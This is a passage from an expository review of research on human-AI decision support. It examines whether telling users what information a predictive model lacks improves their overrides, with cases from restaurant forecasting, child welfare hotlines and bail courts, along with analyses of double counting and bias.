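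An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose a user's own estimates are right on average but have a typical error of 30 units. In ordinary cases the model's prediction is correct. In special cases it is wrong by 90 units because it lacks something the user knows. The user's final estimate is a weighted average of the two, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) depends on the weights:

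| Weight on the model | Typical error, ordinary cases | Typical error, special cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every case | 15 | 47 |
| 0.2 in every case | 24 | 30 |
| 0.8 in ordinary cases, 0.2 in special cases | 6 | 30 |

If half the cases are special, the users in the top and bottom rows have the same average reliance, but the one who tells cases apart is much more accurate. A notice that only lowered trust would move a user from the top row to the middle one, improving decisions in special cases but worsening them in ordinary ones.

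Such a loss of trust can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how common the special cases are. The typical error across all cases falls from 35 to 27 when half of them are special, but rises from 21 to 25 when only one in ten is. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects on accuracy even if the message affected people in the same way. Readers also cannot tell from average accuracy alone whether an improvement came from better judgment or from a general loss of trust that happened to suit the mix of cases.

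### Two restaurants

Vössing, Kühl and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, found that all three outcomes moved in different directions. They worked with a company whose software forecasts a restaurant's hourly revenue for the following week. Managers use the forecasts to decide how many staff to schedule, and can change any figure. Their changes had been making the forecasts slightly worse.

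The researchers added a different display in each of two restaurants, which belonged to the same chain and were less than a kilometre apart. One manager could look up the weather forecast, past revenue and holidays, all of which the model used. The other could look up local events, which it did not use. The researchers recorded three weeks of forecasts before each change and three weeks after it:

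| | Manager shown the model's data | Manager shown events the model lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Confidence in the system's technical competence rose from 3.8 to 5.6 | Confidence in its reliability fell from 3.8 to 3.0 |
| Forecasts the manager changed | 35%, then 63% | 53%, then 51% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 50%, then 44% | 46%, then 41% |
| Changes in the right direction that went too far | 27%, then 14% | 8%, then 17% |
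| Effect of the changes on forecast error | 4.2% higher, then 4.4% lower | 0.7% higher, then 1.7% lower |

The manager who saw the model's data trusted the system more but overrode it almost twice as often. The manager who saw the calendar of events trusted it less but overrode it about as often as before. Both managers' overrides became more accurate. A company that measured only trust would have kept the data display and dropped the calendar, even though the calendar seems to have helped.

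The events manager's answers also resemble the overshooting that Holstein and colleagues feared. Vössing and colleagues had expected that disclosing the model's limits would increase trust, because the manager could then correct the forecast. Instead, the manager became less sure how the system was supposed to help. But this loss of trust did not make the manager depart from the forecasts more often.

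These are case studies of one manager each, so the results show that the three outcomes can diverge, but not how often they do. Three weeks of unusual trade could have produced accuracy changes of this size. Even with the displays, more than 40 percent of the managers' changes to the forecasts were in the wrong direction. The managers tended to raise the forecasts, which Vössing and colleagues attribute to the managers' optimism about their own restaurants, and neither display addressed this directly.

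### When the algorithm seems too simple

A disclosure can also lower trust by making the algorithm seem crude, whether or not it lacks anything important. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products from a chart of the previous ten periods. Participants made their own forecasts, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise theirs.

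Everyone received the same advice from the algorithm. The researchers told one group nothing about how the algorithm worked. They told another that the advice was the average of the previous ten periods, and a third that the advice came from a neural network, whose calculations they explained. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had chosen products for which the two methods gave the same forecasts.

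| What participants learned | Weight on the algorithm | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the method | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 107 units |

The algorithm's error averaged 66 units, so everyone would have done better by following it. The people who learned about the average scored highest on understanding the algorithm (6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the neural network group) but relied on it least. People gave the algorithm less weight if they thought it too simple for the task, but not if they thought it too complex.

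This experiment measured average reliance in a task where participants had no private information, so departing from the algorithm was always a mistake. It therefore cannot show whether disclosure helps people who know something the model lacks. It does show a side effect that listing a model's inputs might also have. A shopkeeper who reads "This forecast uses only past sales" learns that the forecast doesn't account for tomorrow's street festival, but may also decide that such a basic forecast is worthless on ordinary days. Conversely, a long list of inputs might impress people without telling them anything useful.

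Haubitz and colleagues also show why users' requests for an explanation are poor evidence of its effects. Of 450 students they surveyed, 94.9 percent wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. In an exercise with the same class, students who received an explanation followed the algorithm's advice less often than students who received none, even though the advice was always the best possible.

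### Disclosing quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied a different kind of disclosure, which told people how good an AI system is. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label that exposed most, but not all, of the poor ones.

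The labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. When three of the ten systems were poor, participants with labels earned more, by an amount equal to about 1.2 extra correct answers per ten decisions. When six were poor, the gain was about 0.8, and when nine were poor, it was not significant. A study that measured only how often people delegated would not have detected these gains.

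Another group saw complete information about the systems' quality, in a market where nine of the ten systems were poor. People working alone on such tasks are usually right 50 to 60 percent of the time. The good system was right about 90 percent of the time, and participants could always identify it, yet they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions. Full disclosure evidently does not remove every reason people rely on a model too little. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust may be causes.

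The experiment also shows that people may learn little from feedback. Participants found out after every decision whether it was right, but their estimates of how many systems were poor barely improved. However, they faced a new set of systems each time, which made learning harder than it would be with a single model.

These results are about disclosing a model's quality rather than what information it has or lacks, so they apply only indirectly to lists of inputs and prompts. An accuracy label helps people choose between systems, but a hotline worker cannot use it to identify which of today's calls contains something the model has missed.

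The largest review of the subject does not answer the question either. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

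These findings suggest that people often have trouble telling when to rely on AI, so designers have reason to look for other ways to help them. But the review did not examine disclosures about what information a model has and lacks, or separate tasks in which people had private information from those in which they had none. Its standard is also stricter than many organisations need. A hospital that must leave decisions to doctors cannot use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether disclosure improves the decisions doctors make with the tool.

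### Measuring the effect of disclosure

The usual measure of reliance, weight on the algorithm, can mislead when people have private information. Haubitz and colleagues followed the common practice of recording every weight below 0 as 0, which did little harm in their task. But suppose the user who guessed 260 in the earlier demand example learns that the model's prediction of 211 leaves out 90 units, and correctly answers 301. The formula gives a weight of −0.84 because the answer moved away from the prediction, and the researcher records a 0. The user would appear to have ignored the model, despite having relied on it completely for everything except the missing feature.

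Researchers can avoid this by comparing the adjustment each person makes with the adjustment the case needs:

actual adjustment = c + k × needed adjustment + scatter

Both adjustments start from the model's prediction. A perfect user would have c = 0, k = 1 and no scatter. A value of c above zero means that the user raises all predictions, as people may do when they read that a model lacks something valuable. The value of k shows how fully the user's adjustments reflect the missing information. Scatter is everything else, including the user's misreadings of features the model had already handled correctly. If the needed adjustments average zero, then

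average squared error = c² + (1 − k)² × average squared needed adjustment + variance of the scatter

A general loss of trust raises both k and the scatter, because users who rely more on their own estimates add their mistakes along with their knowledge. In the invented example above, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 in every case raises k from 0.5 to 0.8 and the scatter from 15 units to 24. Users who learn when to depart from the model can reach the same k with less scatter.

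By this test, the house-price experiment somewhat supports disclosure, at least for experienced participants. Repeated prompts reduced the unexplained variation in their predictions, whereas a general loss of trust should have increased it.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much the model's prediction should change to account for information it lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* tests this question. The answers would show whether someone who adjusted the prediction poorly had failed to notice the missing information or had misjudged how much it mattered.

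### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would compare different messages on the same task. Participants could predict house prices and see one of five messages with every house:

- no message
- a general warning that the model may lack relevant information
- a list of the model's inputs
- a prompt naming the features the model lacks
- both the list and the prompt

The general warning is the most important addition because it gives people a reason to doubt the model without showing them where to look. If it worked as well as the list and the prompt, their specific content would add no benefit.

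Within each group, half the participants would get feedback after every house and half would get none. Half would see eight features and half forty. The missing features should be unrelated to the model's inputs, so that participants can safely adjust for their full effect. In half the houses, those features should have typical values, which require no adjustment. The other houses should need large adjustments, half upward and half downward.

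Participants would make a first estimate before seeing the model's prediction and a final one afterward, and would rate their trust in the model. At the start, middle and end, the researchers should ask all participants, including those who saw no message, which features they think the model uses. The answers would show whether people who saw the message understood it, and whether the others worked out for themselves what information the model lacks.

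The competing views predict different results:

| If disclosure... | Houses needing no adjustment | Houses needing a large adjustment | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps people tell cases apart | Error stays the same or falls | Error falls | Much less useful than the list or prompt |
| only lowers trust | Error rises | Error falls | Same effect as the list or prompt |
| repeats what people learn anyway | No lasting change with feedback | Error falls at first, then the groups converge with feedback | Little effect |

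The experiment would also compare the list with the prompt. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* implies that a list should be enough. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more when people have many features to read and no immediate feedback. If they are right, the prompt should help most, compared with no message, when people see forty features without feedback. The list might do worse there, because it would have to name more than thirty inputs and leave participants to work out what was missing.

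With 150 people in each of the 20 combinations, the experiment would need 3,000 participants. Paying each of them the $6 base payment that Holstein and colleagues offered would cost $18,000. Each message would have 600 readers, compared with about 220 people per condition in the original house-price experiment. The analysis should treat each person's predictions as related, and the researchers should publish their planned comparisons in advance.

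A follow-up could test whether the messages also help when the missing facts are not on the screen. Researchers could play participants a recorded phone call and give the model only the family's records. Participants could ask for further details before deciding, and researchers could count how often each message led to a useful question.

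## When the missing information overlaps with the inputs or cannot be listed

In an experiment, the missing features can be unrelated to the model's inputs, but at a hotline the two usually overlap. If families with many earlier referrals also tend to be the subject of more alarming calls, a score based only on the referrals already partly reflects how alarming the call is. A worker who reads that the score ignores the call, and then adds the call's full weight, counts the overlap twice.

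This mistake is double counting. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues' term, correlation neglect, covers the wider habit of treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent.

### How double counting works

Suppose that a house's price depends equally on how new it is (X) and how good its finish is (Z):

Y = 0.5X + 0.5Z

Y is how far the price is from the average, in units of $100,000. X and Z are standardized, so 0 is an average house and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Newer houses tend to have better finishes, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.8. The average finish of houses with a given X is then 0.8X.

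A model that has only X learns what houses of each age usually sell for. Replacing Z with its average gives the model's prediction:

0.5X + 0.5 × 0.8X = 0.9X

Newness itself is worth only 0.5X. The other 0.4X is the value of the finish that usually comes with it. For a user who can see the finish, the right correction is the true price minus the prediction:

(0.5X + 0.5Z) − 0.9X = 0.5 × (Z − 0.8X)

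The user should therefore adjust only for the part of Z that X does not predict. The table compares this with a user who knows exactly what a good finish is worth and adds all of 0.5Z:

| House | True price | Model's prediction | Right correction | Prediction plus 0.5Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, good finish (X = 1, Z = 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 1.4 |
| New, average finish (X = 1, Z = 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
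| Average age, good finish (X = 0, Z = 1) | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old, good finish (X = −1, Z = 1) | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −0.4 |

For the first house, the user adds $50,000 when the right correction is $10,000, overshooting by $40,000. For the second, the user makes no adjustment because the finish is average. But an average finish is poor for a house this new, so the estimate should come down by $40,000.

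The user's error is 0.4X whatever the finish. It is typically $40,000, compared with $30,000 for the model alone. The user would have done better to accept the model's estimate, even though the notice they believed was accurate and they knew the exact value of a good finish.

This reversal happens only when the overlap is strong. If the correlation is r, the typical error is 0.5r for the user who adds everything and 0.5√(1 − r²) for the model alone. Adding everything therefore helps until r reaches about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.4, the user's typical error would be $20,000 and the model's would be $46,000.

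### What a notice would have to tell users

"The model does not know the finish" leaves out two facts that the user needs. One is the finish that is typical of houses this new, and the other is the value of a departure from it. A better notice might read, "This prediction assumes a finish rating of 8, which is usual for a house built in 2004. Each point above or below that changes the price by about $20,000." (These figures are invented.)

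The typical value must be the one that is typical of cases with the same inputs. One participant in the house-price experiment assumed that the model's prediction was for a house with an average finish, and adjusted from there. That works for a house of average age, but for a new house it leads to the error in the second row of the table.

A designer who knew only the strength of the overlap could offer a rule of thumb. In this example, a user who added about a third of the finish's full value (1 − 0.8², or 36 percent) would have a typical error of $24,000, less than the model's alone. The designer could explain in the notice that the prediction already reflects much of the finish, so users should adjust by about a third as much as they otherwise would.

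Unfortunately, designers can write such notices most easily when users need them least, because anyone with enough data to calculate the typical finish could usually add the finish to the model. Holstein and colleagues point out that a feature is often missing because no dataset contains it, so nobody can check how much it overlaps with the inputs. Designers then have to rely on theory or experts' knowledge of the field. They could also record the feature for a sample of cases.

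Sometimes, though, people record information that the model cannot use. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, hotline staff wrote down each allegation, but the text never reached the state servers that produced the scores. The county and the tool's developers also chose to keep the inputs narrow. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving people one kind of information that the model clearly lacks may be essential if they are to add anything to it.

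Narrow inputs make it easy to remember what the model lacks, but they do not remove the overlap, since a family's history may still predict what the next caller will report. The county's training dealt with this partly through examples in which the call alone determines whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. If the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, the team should not investigate, even if the score is high. Staff do not have to estimate the overlap in these cases, but most calls are less clear.

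The house-price experiment was a weak test of double counting because heating hardly varied between the houses. A direct test would give different groups of participants correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 between the missing feature (Z) and the model's input (X). Some participants would see no notice, some would see a notice naming the missing feature, and some would see a notice that also gave its typical value for each case. Researchers could then estimate the weights participants gave Z and X when adjusting the model's output. At a correlation of 0.8, someone who adjusts correctly would give Z a weight of 0.5 and X a weight of −0.4, while someone who double counts would give X a weight of zero.

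### Information that people cannot put into words

Some private information is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to describe it. An experienced hotline worker may notice that a caller is holding something back but be unable to explain how. Holstein and colleagues warn that asking for an explanation can make the judgment worse.

Psychologists have seen this in ordinary judgments. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' did. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons that are easy to state and then change their opinions to fit.

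In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who wrote a description of the robber's face were later worse at picking him out of a set of photographs. Many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and found the effect again. It was much larger when people wrote the description shortly before seeing the photographs than when they wrote it straight after the video.

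Judging jams and faces is very different from judging child protection cases, and experts may have better words for what they perceive than students do. But the experiments are a reason to be careful about asking workers to itemise their impressions of a caller on a form just before they decide. They also count against a safeguard that Allegheny workers suggested, a written reason for each change to the score. Supervisors still need a record of why a worker departed from the score. One compromise is for workers to record an overall judgment first and explain it afterwards, so that the explanation cannot change the judgment.

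A prompt can avoid the problem by naming the source of the information instead of its content. For example, "This score does not reflect anything you heard on the call" directs attention to the call without requiring a list of signs. Holstein and colleagues envision this kind of prompt for a patient's manner or a student's motivation, but they did not test it.

Designers could also word the prompt as "How worrying was this call compared with others about families with similar histories?" An experienced worker may be able to answer this without giving reasons. The comparison is a verbal version of Z − 0.8X, so it discourages double counting too. New staff would find the question harder because they have heard few calls.

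Another remedy is to learn from what experts do instead of what they say. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict hotline workers' past decisions. Only one worker had decided each case, so the researchers could not directly check whether workers agreed. Instead, they measured how much each worker's past decisions influenced a prediction. If the model was confident and its confidence came from many workers' decisions, they inferred that the workers would have agreed.

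A second model then learned from the workers' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest. It was significantly more precise on cases that workers treated as high-risk but whose risk did not show up in foster care placements, the outcome the county's tool predicts.

This method can capture rules that workers follow without stating them, but only if the rules depend on recorded facts. The model still has no access to what the caller says. The researchers also warn that workers may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, which past decisions alone cannot reveal. They suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups, and taking any difference as a warning sign, not as proof.

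Researchers could test prompts about tacit information by playing hotline workers recorded calls from old cases and showing them the scores. One group would see no prompt, a second would be prompted to consider the call, and a third would be asked to list worrying signs before deciding. If writing down the signs harms judgment, the third group should do worse than the second at identifying children who were later admitted to hospital with injuries. A fourth group could rate each call before listing the signs, to test whether that order avoids the harm.

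### Prompts that invite biased judgments

Prompts about impressions also risk making a misreading look like the information the model needed, as when a doctor misreads the emotions of patients from other backgrounds.

Even a factual list of missing information can lead to bias. Bail algorithms often leave out race, so a complete list of what such an algorithm lacks would include it. A judge who thought they should adjust for what was on the list would have an excuse to discriminate.

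Bias can also combine with double counting. If police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, a score based on earlier arrests will already be too high for Black defendants. A judge who then treats race as a further sign of risk adds to that error. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the unequal effect of judges' release decisions. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which is the use of group membership as a stand-in for unknown facts about an individual.

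Whether inviting people to depart from a score makes decisions more or less fair therefore depends on who they are and what they add.

### Discretion in child welfare

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied race in decisions at the Allegheny hotline, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The county later supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected shares of children whom workers screened in, or whom the tool would have screened in by itself:

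| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers with the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. But the gap was already nearly as small before the county introduced the tool, so the workers mainly kept the tool from widening it. The tool-alone gap also depends on the cutoff. The "tool alone" row assumes the county investigated every child with a high-risk label, 58 percent of the total. If it had investigated only children with the "mandatory" label, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

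A smaller gap does not by itself show better decisions, and the accuracy comparison reversed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool alone seemed more accurate than workers using it (51.0 versus 46.5 percent). In the corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4 versus 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they add that workers are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

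In the randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, access to the score seems to have corrected the workers' decisions. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led teams to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

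Grimon and Mills also estimated that if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores, it would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children at higher rates than workers did without the tool. The workers and the score therefore each seem to have limited a disparity that the other alone would have produced.

### Discretion in court

The evidence from courts is less favourable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people usually depart from algorithmic advice in the wrong cases, and that their discretion can add inconsistency and bias. It treats the Allegheny workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, who overrode faulty scores, as an exception.

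In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could override it. Jailed defendants cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, using the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

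An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm and were as likely as the rest to override it.

The better and worse judges used the information that the algorithm had in similar ways, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey about decisions to require money bail, the worse judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The worse judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more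 likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group, which suggests that a court need not choose between accuracy and fairness. The survey evidence is only suggestive, because judges may not accurately report what influences them.

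Uneven use of a tool can widen gaps between groups even when its advice is the same for everyone. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a 2011 change in Kentucky, where judges already saw a risk score. The state began adding a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges became more lenient in these cases by 10 to 15 percentage points. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A prompt could have the same effect if courts or hospitals serving different populations used it at different rates.

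Judges may also depart from an algorithm's recommendations because they have aims other than reducing risk. In Virginia, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, according to the 2019 abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The abstract of the published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), does not repeat this finding, but it reports that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other aims. Following the recommendations strictly would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old because of their youth may agree with the risk score, and if so, a notice about missing information would not correct any error.

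### Making prompts safer

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant factors that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. A prompt in each case could say, "This score does not consider whether the defendant can afford bail or is receiving treatment for addiction." This would direct judges to the kind of information that the better judges already used. A general prompt, such as "You may know things about this defendant that the score does not reflect," would equally support a judge who relies on race. The prompt should name specific facts that people can check and leave out characteristics that the law forbids judges to consider.

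Designers might also try to prevent bias by removing inputs that are closely related to race. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) shows in a theoretical model that this can backfire. If the decision-maker has biased beliefs about a group, a less informative prediction does less to correct those beliefs. So when a designer removes an input, users may rely on a stereotype instead.

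A court could test the two prompts by randomly assigning each bail session to the specific prompt, the general one or neither. Researchers would compare misconduct at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, and racial gaps among defendants with the same risk score. They should report the results for each judge and courthouse as well as overall, because the Kentucky gap came mostly from differences between judges.

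For impressions such as a patient's emotional state, it may be safer for the prompt to send the doctor to a better source. For example, the tool could display "The model has no data on how much pain the patient is in. Ask the patient to rate it from 0 to 10." The doctor would then rely on the patient's own report, given through an interpreter if necessary, instead of reading the patient's face. Patients may still use the scale differently, and some cannot answer.

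Researchers could test this with videos of patients from several cultures who had rated their own pain. Doctors from the same cultures would use a model to help them estimate each patient's need for treatment. Beforehand, they would see either no prompt, a prompt to consider the patient's pain, or the same prompt with the patient's rating. If the prompt alone increases errors mainly when doctor and patient come from different cultures, designers should not use it without the rating.
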